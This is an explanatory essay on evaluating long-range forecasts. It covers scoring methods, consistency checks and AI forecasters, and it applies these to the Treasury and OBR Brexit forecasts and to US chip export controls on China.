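Suppose three advisers put the chance that the reading reform will pay for itself at 20%, 40% and 80%. Nobody can score them until 2051, but the ministry has to decide now which of them to believe. It could look at their record on shorter-term questions, check whether each adviser's answers are consistent, compare their forecasts with other people's, or look for earlier events on which their predictions differ.

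### A record on nearer questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute set out to learn whether people who predict the next few years well hold different views about the distant future. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and 89 experts. Over four months they answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some due by 2024 and others extending to 2100. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

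By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned slow-moving figures or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

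The biggest surprises came from AI, which advanced faster than either group expected:

| What AI had achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

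Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The groups tied on overall accuracy but not on every subject, so the ministry should judge its advisers on questions about schools rather than on a general score.

The tournament's short-range results did not show which group to believe about 2100, because participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each long-term risk. Short-range skill may still carry over to longer periods, since nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. But even if it carries over perfectly, it can't settle a disagreement when accurate forecasters are equally common on both sides.

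Thirty-eight questions may also be too few to rank such similar people. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. The article describes a quicker test, developed by a team led by Mark Himmelstein, that combines a few real forecasts with puzzles, such as continuing a pattern or revising a probability after new evidence. The test predicts more than 60% of the variation in people's performance elsewhere, though it is better at identifying poor forecasters than outstanding ones. But that performance is on short-range questions, so it is still unclear whether the same people will do well over 24 years. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether the people who were accurate after three years are also accurate after eight.

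### Answers that fit together

The ministry can check an adviser's answers against each other on the day she gives them. One test is whether her yearly and long-term estimates fit the formula for how a constant risk builds up over time. For example, a 1% chance of nuclear war each year means a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4% chance of at least one over a century. Some people add up the yearly risks and get 100%, which is too high. Others give 1% for the whole century, which is far too low.

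Tetlock and colleagues used the formula to test the forecasts in their 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance within five years, 50% within ten and 80% within 25. Starting from 20%, the formula gives 36% for ten years and 67% for 25, so her answers differ from it by 14 and 13 points, or 13.5 on average. Across all the real forecasts, the average gap was about 8 points. Adding up the risks instead fit the forecasts less well, with an average gap of about 10 points.

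The researchers had also asked in 1997 about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares the average answers with what the formula gives if the ten-year risk stays constant:

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Formula, starting from 5% | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
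| Formula, starting from 13% | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The experts' answers are fairly consistent with each other, while the others' long-range answers look much too low for their ten-year figure. But a group average can look inconsistent even when every member is consistent. If half the group saw no risk and the other half saw a 26% risk every ten years, the average would be 13% for ten years but only about 48% for a century. So the test should be applied to each person's answers separately.

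A forecaster can also fail the test for a good reason, because the formula assumes a constant risk and she may expect the risk to rise or fall. Passing the test proves little, since someone who gives every event a zero chance over every period is consistent.

Two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the true risk is 20% every five years and a forecaster wrongly starts at 50%. If she applies the formula, she will say 75% for ten years and 97% for 25. If she barely adjusts for the longer periods and says 60% for both, she will be closer to the true figures of 36% and 67%. Among the nuclear experts, accuracy and consistency did go together. But across nuclear weapons and borders combined, specialists' forecasts did not fit the formula significantly better than generalists' did, so the evidence that consistent forecasters are more accurate is weak.

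For a policy, checking the steps by which it is supposed to work is often more useful. Suppose the adviser who said 40% also thinks there is a 30% chance that the pupils will still be ahead at sixteen. She gives the reform a 60% chance of paying off if they are and a 10% chance if they aren't. These three numbers imply an overall chance of 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%, not 40%, so she has to change at least one of the four. The check can't show which one is wrong, but it gives the ministry something specific to ask her about.

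A question's wording can matter even more than the arithmetic. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experienced forecasters would probably be swayed less, but the institute had not tested them. An adviser who estimates small risks should therefore give them in both forms.

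### Scoring forecasters against each other

Consistency checks give nobody a reason to work hard on a forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to pay for accuracy when nobody can check the answer. Forecasters are divided into two teams that can't communicate, and each person tries to predict the other team's median forecast. The closer she gets, the more she earns. If she expects the other team to be careful and well informed, her best guess at their answer is also her best guess at the truth.

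The method can be used for a policy's effects as well as for distant events, by asking forecasters what would happen with the policy and without it. The questions need careful wording. A forecaster asked how many people will die "if the government requires masks" may give a high number because she thinks a government would require them only in a severe epidemic. Karger and colleagues therefore asked forecasters to assume that the policy took effect immediately and that nothing else changed.

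Reciprocal scoring can lead forecasters to agree on the same mistake. Suppose the ministry uses it for the reading reform, and most forecasters have read a glowing report on the pilot. One of them knows that the teachers wrote the test themselves. She believes the reform has a 25% chance of succeeding but expects the other team's median to be 40%. If her penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of (0.25 − 0.40)² = 0.0225 for answering honestly and none for saying 40%. An ordinary Brier score in 2051 would favor the honest answer, since by her own beliefs she would expect a penalty of 0.19 for saying 25% and 0.21 for saying 40%. Under reciprocal scoring, she does better by leaving the pilot's flaw out of her forecast. Both teams then settle on 40%, and their agreement can be mistaken for evidence that the forecast is right.

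Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make such secrets rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This calculation assumes that the 50 searches are independent, which is reasonable for a fact that anyone might look up but not for a mistaken assumption that everyone learned from the same textbook.

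Forecasters might also agree on an answer that takes no effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and the prize would be the same. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

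Karger and colleagues tested prizes for accurate forecasts on 1,284 people recruited online. In June 2021 the participants made ten forecasts for the end of the month, on subjects such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which could win a prize for being close to the real outcome, for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The two groups with an incentive to be accurate had nearly identical errors on their central forecasts, and both did better than the lottery group. On the full ranges people gave, those aiming at the superforecasters scored slightly worse than those aiming at the outcome.

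Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this was an easier test than the method would face in practice. The participants had reason to think the panel they were predicting knew more than they did, and the panel was competing to be close to the real outcome. Two teams that had only each other to predict might have behaved differently.

Karger and colleagues tried that arrangement in August 2020 with two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters. The teams estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19, and they ranked the policies in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). They also forecast total deaths without any new policy. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths for 2020, and the country recorded almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by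 the end of September. The teams could therefore agree about the policies while underestimating how severe the epidemic would be.

The ranking of policies is harder to judge. The forecasters had little faith in banning gatherings of more than 50 people, and later research also offered little support for it. They thought a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, but the orders they studied were often less strict. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes given forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, usually by a small margin.

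Other methods compare people's answers in more complicated ways. Peer prediction pays someone according to how well her report predicts another person's, using a model of how people form their beliefs. Lehmann describes an experiment in which players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth, while players who received a flat fee were more honest. The Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and how they think others will answer. Most tests of it tell people that honesty pays best without explaining the scoring. Hearing this seems to be enough to make people more honest. In one study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when no money was at stake, 47% when told that honest answers paid best, and 44% when the donation was real. After reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to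 recommend using them yet.

A self-resolving prediction market lets people learn from each other as they go. In the version that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The last few people receive a flat fee, and the final forecast stands in for the truth when the market pays everyone else. If the previous forecast was *p*, yours is *q* and the final one is *r*, your payment is proportional to

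$$r \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1 - r)\ln\frac{1 - q}{1 - p}.$$

Suppose you lower the forecast for the reading reform from 40% to 30%. If the market closes at 20%, you earn 0.066 units for moving it in the right direction. If it closes at 50%, you lose 0.067. Because the final forecaster has seen everyone's contribution, you have a reason to reveal what you know and let the others build on it.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, share prior beliefs and receive independent information. If they all rely on the same flawed pilot, the final forecast will contain the pilot's error and the market will pay the forecasters who repeated it first.

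When there is some chance of checking a forecast against the outcome, it is safer to rely on that check. Lehmann notes that an ordinary accuracy score still rewards honesty even if only a few forecasts are ever scored. The ministry could ask its advisers to forecast the results of ten education trials, one or two of which will report soon, and pay the advisers for their accuracy on those one or two. As long as the advisers don't know which trials will report soon, they have a reason to take care over all ten.

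### Early questions that divide rival views

Often the ministry only needs to know which adviser is right about the reform, not which is the better forecaster in general. An early result can help if the advisers predict different results and say beforehand what they would conclude from them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore proposes grading forecasters and also grading questions by how much an early answer would reveal about the distant outcome.

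Suppose a supporter gives the reform a 60% chance of paying off and a sceptic gives it 10%. The ministry asks each of them how likely it is that the pupils will be ahead in their exams at sixteen, and what they would think of the reform in either case:

| | Chance of a lead at sixteen | Chance of paying off if there is a lead | Chance of paying off if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 70% | 80% | 13% |
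| Sceptic | 20% | 30% | 5% |

If there is no lead, the two end up eight points apart instead of 50, mostly because the supporter has lost confidence. If there is a lead, both become more hopeful but remain 50 points apart, so they will need another question. Reading scores at age eight would be even less useful if both expect them to rise, since the likelihood ratio would then be close to 1.

Short-run questions that would help settle long-run disputes have proved hard to find. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. If people have very different expectations for 2100 but similar ones for the next few years, what happens in those years can do little to settle their dispute.

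One tournament question that does divide the groups is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1.

The AI results already known also favour the experts, who gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that exaggerates the evidence, because the same burst of progress probably produced all four results. They also concern only how fast AI improves, which is one part of the disagreement about extinction. A superforecaster can accept that AI improved faster than she expected and still think it unlikely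 to kill everyone, unless she had said in advance that such progress would change her mind.

Tetlock and colleagues found the same problem in the debate about long-range forecasting. Neither sceptics nor optimists have ever said how well or badly forecasters would have to do to change their minds, so either side can explain away almost any result. The researchers suggest that the two sides agree on bets in advance, including how far each will revise its view after a given outcome, and that someone keep a public record of whether they make those revisions.

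Discussion can't replace such commitments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the 2022 tournament paid people for reasons that improved other participants' forecasts, yet few changed their minds, even among the most active. Some participants later blamed the format. One recalled that replies to written comments often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that his teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Better conversations might have changed participants' forecasts more, but participants might also have been right to hold firm if they heard nothing new.

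### What AI forecasters add

AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and on short-range questions they now come close to the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with its ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

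The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a separate test. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' scores came from a single round in 2024. Another limitation is that half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did worse on these questions than they would have by copying that price, and that none clearly did better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters saw the price too, so comparing them with AI may still be fair, but the comparison is weaker evidence of how either would do on a question without a market, such as what effect a reading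 reform will have in 2051.

The ministry could use an AI forecaster to check its advisers' consistency, or to draft hundreds of early questions and pick out the ones the advisers disagree on. It could also add several AI forecasts to a panel. But models trained on largely the same text may make the same errors, so their agreement deserves the same suspicion as agreement between two human teams.

Testing AI on past events avoids the long wait for results. Someone could ask a model to estimate, as if it were 1997, how likely Pakistan is to test a nuclear weapon within five years. But the model's training data probably covers Pakistan's 1998 tests, so a confident answer may show only recall. Telling the model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were asked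 to pretend not to know the answers. A web search can also reveal the outcome if an article dated before the event has since been updated.

According to the research group Epoch AI, ForecastBench avoids leaks by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. That works well for questions that resolve in weeks, but a 24-year forecast tested this way takes 24 years to score. A fair test on past events would need a model trained on nothing written after the forecast date and unable to search for anything written later.

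## How do these tests apply to Brexit and to chip export controls?

Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, and the United States restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China in October 2022. People on both sides of each dispute have made claims about effects ten or more years away. No lottery created a comparison group for either policy, so every estimate of its effect depends on an argument about what would have happened otherwise. Ten years of data are enough to test parts of the Brexit claims. The chip controls are four years old, and the evidence so far fits both of the main claims about them.

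### Two forecasts from the same Treasury

In the spring of 2016 the British Treasury published two forecasts of the effects of leaving the EU. In April it estimated that if Britain left and negotiated a trade agreement with the EU, the economy would be 6.2% smaller after 15 years than if it had stayed, equivalent to £4,300 per household. Its May forecast covered two years and predicted a recession, with output 3.6% lower than it would otherwise have been. Public Finance's *EU exit will see economy shrink and unemployment increase, Treasury warns* quoted the Treasury's warning of a "profound economic shock".

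The April forecast was unusually easy to check for a claim of its kind. It gave an outcome, a size, a date and a comparison with staying in, but no probability. It also specified an exit with a trade agreement, which Britain eventually got. The 15 years run until about 2031, so the forecast can't be fully judged yet.

The Treasury's May forecast was wrong. The economy kept growing, and unemployment fell from 4.9% in mid-2016 to 4.0% two years later. Even before the vote, the economist Andrew Lilico had pointed out in *The Spectator* that the predicted recession depended on how the lost output was spread across quarters. The Treasury's main scenario had output shrinking by 0.1% in each of four quarters. If output had instead shrunk by 0.2% in the first and third quarters and stayed flat in the second and fourth, the total loss would have been the same, but it would not have met the usual definition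 of a recession, which is two consecutive quarters of falling output.

Some of the Treasury's assumptions also turned out to be wrong. It assumed the government would begin the formal exit process at once, but the government did so only in March 2017. It also left out any response from the Bank of England, which cut interest rates after the vote. These assumptions were public beforehand, so it is fair to take them into account, but nobody can say exactly how much of the error they explain.

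A recession is a state of the whole economy, not the effect of one policy, and the Treasury's forecast of the Brexit vote's effect did less badly than its forecast of a recession. Born and colleagues later compared Britain with similar countries and estimated that the vote had reduced output by 1.7% to 2.5% by 2018. If that estimate is right, Britain grew, but more slowly than it would have without the vote, and the Treasury was right that the vote would reduce output but overstated the effect by a factor of between one and a half and two.

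### How one failure became a verdict on both

The Treasury had encouraged people to treat the long-term and short-term forecasts as one. In his foreword to the May analysis (HM Treasury, 2016), the chancellor, George Osborne, wrote, "We already know the long-term effects of a vote to leave", and added that now "we know" the short-term shock too. His speech at the launch, *HM Treasury analysis on the immediate economic impact of leaving the EU*, also began with the long-run figure. Leave campaigners called all such warnings "Project Fear", and when the recession didn't come, many people concluded that the other warnings were worthless too.

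Official forecasters still face this complaint. Peter Lilley, a business secretary in Margaret Thatcher's government, told the governor of the Bank of England at a House of Lords hearing that the effects on trade had been "very small" and that the Bank had been "absolutely wrong" about Brexit, according to City AM's *Is Brexit really to blame for the Chancellor's growth headache?*

But the absence of a recession in 2017 was weak evidence about 2031, because the two forecasts relied on different causes. The Treasury expected a recession because frightened households and companies would cut their spending. It expected the long-run loss mainly because new barriers would reduce trade with the EU, leaving British companies less specialised and facing less competition. Critics dismissed the long-run forecast before those barriers took effect in January 2021.

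The failed recession forecast should still have lowered confidence in the long-run forecast a little, because the same department made both during a campaign in which its minister had taken a side. Suppose that avoiding a recession was 60% likely if the long-run forecast was right and 80% likely if it was wrong. Someone who had given the long-run forecast a 50% chance of being right should then have lowered that chance to 43%.

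No country had left the EU's trading bloc before, so there was no close precedent to supply a base rate. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead up to the referendum* gave this as one reason why any estimate would be highly uncertain. The nearest reference class was trade reforms, which economists have studied in many countries. Most of those countries were removing trade barriers, which has generally raised productivity. This suggests that adding barriers lowers productivity, but the effect may not be exactly the reverse.

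### The official 4%

The most quoted figure in the Brexit debate comes from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster. Since March 2020, the OBR has assumed that trading with the EU under a typical free trade agreement will leave productivity 4% lower in the long run than if Britain had remained a member. The figure comes from a range of outside studies of such agreements, according to the OBR's *Brexit analysis* (2025). The OBR also assumes that imports and exports will both end up about 15% lower, based on an average of outside studies.

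The 4% is an assumption taken from studies that economists made before the new trade rules took effect, so it can't confirm those studies' forecasts. People often quote it as if it measured damage already done. The OBR says it has neither the mandate nor the resources to keep estimating Brexit's effect separately, and that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine make the effect very hard to isolate.

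The OBR compares its assumptions with new data, and its reviews between 2021 and 2024 repeatedly found that trade was developing roughly as it had assumed. In March 2024 it called the 15% figure "broadly on track", though trade in goods and trade in services had diverged sharply since the pandemic. In June 2026 the Treasury minister Torsten Bell told Parliament that the OBR's assumptions had not changed as of that spring's forecast (Bell's answer, *Economic Growth*).

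These reviews provide more evidence about trade than about productivity. Trade is an intermediate indicator here, and the estimate that 15% less trade lowers productivity by 4% comes from the earlier studies. If those studies overestimated the effect, trade could fall as predicted while productivity fell much less.

The OBR was wrong about migration for years. It had assumed that the new immigration rules would reduce net migration to 129,000 a year, but the figure was still 331,000 in 2024. It then fell to 171,000 in 2025, and the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts 120,000 for the year to mid-2026. This is close to the original assumption, but the recent fall reflects visa restrictions introduced since 2023 and the departure of many students who arrived when immigration was high. How accurate a forecast looks can therefore depend on the year in which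 it is checked, even though the forecast itself is no better.

The productivity figures have also changed. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics published a new way of counting hours worked, which makes more allowance for holidays. Its estimate of growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 rose from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. Over 14 years, the difference adds up to more than 8%, about twice the effect the OBR attributes to Brexit.

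This revision doesn't show that Brexit did less harm. It covers years before and after the referendum, and it barely changes total output or output per worker. But anyone who has compared Britain's output per hour with other countries' now needs to repeat the comparison. The OBR finalised its October forecast too early to use the new figures and will consider them for the next one.

### Estimating the loss after ten years

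*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, November 2025) is the fullest attempt so far to measure the effect. It uses two methods with different weaknesses, and estimates that by 2025 the process of leaving had reduced British output by 6% to 8%.

The first compares Britain with 33 other countries. From 2006 to 2016, British output per head grew at about the same rate as the average of these countries, so the economists used their growth after 2016 to estimate how Britain would have grown without Brexit. There is no single right way to average 33 countries, so they tried five. One counts every country equally, one gives more weight to large economies, one to large economies near Britain, and one to Britain's main trading partners. The fifth, called a synthetic control, uses the weights that best reproduce Britain's output per head before the vote. In early 2025, British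 output per head was between 6% and 10% lower than these methods estimated it would have been without Brexit, with an average gap of 8%.

The second method compares British companies with each other. The economists measured how exposed about 7,000 companies were to the EU before the vote, averaging six measures such as the share of sales that went to the EU and the share of staff who came from there. They then tested whether growth slowed more at the exposed companies:

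$$Y_{it} = \beta\,(E_i \times \text{Post}_t) + f_i + m_t + e_{it}.$$

Here *Y* is the growth of an outcome, such as investment, at company *i* in year *t*. *E* is the company's exposure on a scale from 0 to 1, and Post is 0 before the referendum and 1 afterwards. The term *f* accounts for each company's usual growth, *m* for anything that affects all companies in the same year, and *e* for chance. The main result is *β*, the change in growth that goes with exposure. Productivity at a company with the average exposure of about 0.1 grew by about half a percentage point a year less than it would have with no exposure. By 2023 this had added up to about 3.5%. Together with the losses of investment and jobs, this implies that output was 6% lower.

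This method leaves out any harm that Brexit did to companies with no links to the EU, because *m* includes whatever happens to everyone. A hairdresser whose customers spent less because Brexit worried them would count as unaffected. That may be why the estimate is lower than the one from comparing countries. Exposed companies invested less and hired fewer people, but the economists found no significant link between exposure and growth in sales or in output per worker.

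The economists then compared their estimates with forecasts from around the time of the vote:

| Forecast or estimate | Size of the loss |
|---|---|
| Average of economists' long-run forecasts, 2016 | about 4% |
| Treasury's forecast for 15 years after leaving, with a trade agreement | 6.2% |
| OBR's long-run assumption, for productivity | 4% |
| Bloom and colleagues' estimate for 2021 | 4% to 6% |
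| Bloom and colleagues' estimate for 2025 | 6% to 8% |

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the forecasts were accurate over five years but underestimated the loss over ten. In a later version of their summary, they were slightly more cautious and called the forecasts "relatively accurate in the short to medium term". They also narrowed the estimated loss of investment from 12–18% to 12–13%.

Even the more cautious wording may overstate how accurate the forecasts were. The average forecast of 4% was for the long run, so a loss of that size after five years means the damage came faster than most forecasters expected. Much of it also seems to have had a cause other than trade barriers, since the largest effects on productivity within companies came between 2018 and 2020, before the barriers existed. The economists attribute these effects partly to uncertainty, lower spending on innovation and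 the time managers spent preparing. In surveys, nearly one finance chief in ten reported spending six hours or more a week on Brexit. Forecasters who had considered only trade therefore got close to the right number for 2021 partly by luck.

The two estimates also differ on timing. The OBR judged that about two-fifths of its 4% loss, or 1.6%, had already happened when the trade agreement began in January 2021, whereas Bloom and colleagues put the loss that year at 4% to 6%. Their figure includes lost jobs as well as lower productivity, which may explain some of the gap, but unless the lost jobs explain most of it, the two estimates can't both be right about how quickly the damage came.

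### The comparison countries and the pandemic

The most common objection concerns the United States, which has a weight of 61.4% in the synthetic control, followed by Estonia with 10.9% and Greece with 9.5%. American growth since 2016 owes much to technology companies, and the United States suffered much less than Europe from the 2022 jump in gas prices. Critics therefore argue that Britain would have fallen behind this mixture of countries even without Brexit. Bloom replied that Britain was growing fast before the vote and could have at least partly kept up with America, according to Hiru News' *Brexit cost 6% of UK economy, Bank of England data suggests*.

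This objection somewhat weakens the case for the highest estimates, since the synthetic control is one of the two methods that produce them. But the method that gives more weight to large, nearby economies depends much less on the United States, and it still gives a loss of 6%. Some of those neighbours probably lost output themselves because trade with Britain became harder, which would make 6% too low. However, all five averages assume that Britain would have kept pace with other countries for another decade because it had done so for the previous one. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that assumption, and weighting the countries differently would not resolve that doubt.

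Bloom and colleagues also ran the synthetic control on each of the other countries, as if it too had voted to leave in 2016. Britain's output and investment, relative to its synthetic control, were at the bottom of the range. The method is therefore unlikely to have produced Britain's gap by chance, but the test doesn't rule out the possibility that something else hurt only Britain.

If the pandemic did more lasting damage in Britain than elsewhere, comparing Britain with other countries would overstate the harm from Brexit. The comparison of companies is less vulnerable to this problem, because the economists had asked each company how the pandemic affected it. Adjusting for the answers changed the results little, and the companies hit hardest by Brexit were not the ones hit hardest by the pandemic. The energy shock is harder to rule out on this evidence. It would distort the comparison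 of companies if those with close ties to the EU, such as manufacturers, also used more energy.

The economist Julian Jessop accepts that uncertainty harmed investment, especially at small companies, but thinks the effect is passing. In *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, he notes that uncertainty has eased, business investment has begun to recover, and Britain no longer stands out from Germany and France.

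His argument suggests a way to separate the remaining views. If uncertainty caused most of the loss, investment should catch up and the gap in output should start to shrink, but if trade barriers caused most of it, the gap should stay or grow. The evidence so far is mixed. In the comparison of countries, the gap in investment has levelled off while the gap in output has kept widening. The OBR reports that business investment grew by about 2.5% in the first half of 2026, more than it had expected, but thinks some of that strength will not last. Several more years of the same comparison would be more informative than further debate about 2025, because the two explanations now predict different paths for the gap in output.

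At the end of 2026, the evidence supports the forecast of a slow loss of output much better than it supports either an immediate recession or no loss. It doesn't establish whether the loss is closer to 4% or 8%, or how much of it is permanent. The evidence also covers only output, so it can't show whether the loss was worth it to the many people who voted to leave so that Parliament would control British laws and borders.

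The policy may also change before the Treasury's 15 years are up. Britain and the EU are negotiating over food standards and emissions trading, among other things. If they remove some of the barriers, the economy of 2031 will reflect a different policy from the one the Treasury assessed.

### Two claims about chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies without a licence from selling China the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence or the machines for making advanced chips. Developers need enormous numbers of these chips to train and run AI models. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said of such technologies that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Supporters claim the controls will keep China's computing power well below America's for many years.

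Opponents claim that the export controls will speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Before 2022, Chinese companies mostly bought their AI chips from the American company Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers struggled to find customers. Companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, which can use the money to improve its products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument in May 2025, when he called the controls "a failure". He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

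People usually treat these claims as opposites, but both could be true. China's supply of new computing power is the sum of what it imports and what it makes. If the controls reduce imports by *m* and raise domestic production by *d*, they change the total by

$$d - m.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that in 2032 China would import 80 units of computing power and make 20 without controls, but import 10 and make 50 with them. Chinese factories would make two and a half times as much because of the controls, as opponents predicted, but China would get 60 units instead of 100, as supporters predicted. The controls would increase China's total computing power only if its factories made more than 90 units.

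A debate about whether the controls "work" therefore needs two separate claims, each with a date:

> 1. In 2032, China will add less AI computing power than it would have without the controls.
> 2. In 2032, Chinese companies will make more AI computing power than they would have without the controls.

The two halves of the policy also push Chinese production in opposite directions. The ban on chips gives Huawei more customers, while the ban on machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China. Someone could consistently support the ban on machines and oppose the ban on chips.

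The counterfactual is especially hard to establish for the second claim, because China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. The government created a large investment fund for it in 2014. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips. Chinese chip production would probably have grown after 2022 anyway, so its growth alone doesn't show that the controls accelerated it.

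Past embargoes offer only a rough base rate. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc, and Soviet computing stayed far behind. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its strict rules for arms exports, and European manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Supporters of the chip controls can cite the first case and opponents the second. But central planning may explain much of the Soviet failure, and Europe already had capable satellite makers. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, they give people little reason to change their initial estimate of whether the chip controls will work.

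### Rules that keep changing

The controls have changed so often that it is unclear which version a result in 2032 would test:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The first rules cover chips that are both powerful and quick to exchange data. Nvidia slows the data exchange and sells China modified chips, including the H800. |
| October 2023 | The Commerce Department bans the modified chips too. Nvidia designs a weaker one, the H20. |
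| December 2024 | New rules add the fast memory that AI chips need, and more kinds of machines. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of the H20. |
| July–August 2025 | It allows them again, in return for 15% of the revenue. |
| December 2025 | President Trump says that Nvidia may sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%. |

The DeepSeek episode shows why these dates matter. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. It had reported training the model this one was built on with 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Many commentators declared that the controls had failed, but the episode showed that the first version of the rules left a large gap and was much weaker evidence about the later versions.

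Because the rules change often, supporters can also blame any failure on the periods when the rules were loose, and opponents can blame any damage on the periods when they were tight. Anyone making a claim about 2032 should therefore state which rules they are assuming. For example, a supporter could make one forecast for what will happen if the United States keeps the October 2023 rules in force, and another for what will happen if it allows regular sales of the H200.

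Chinese policy has also changed. In 2025 the Chinese government pressed companies not to buy the H20, even when Washington allowed the sales, so some of the extra demand for Huawei's chips comes from that pressure. The government might have applied it whether or not the American controls existed, or the controls might have prompted it.

### Why a shortage fits both claims

Four years after the first chip export controls, China is short of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has only about 7% as much computing capacity. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones do less work for the same amount of energy. Electricity is not the obstacle, since China has plenty.

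The 7% figure suggests that a shortage of chips is holding China back, as effective controls would cause. Supporters can present this as proof that the controls are working, but the figure compares only two sites, and a country could spread its chips over many smaller ones. Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad. And American companies might have built larger data centres than Chinese ones even without the controls, because they have spent more.

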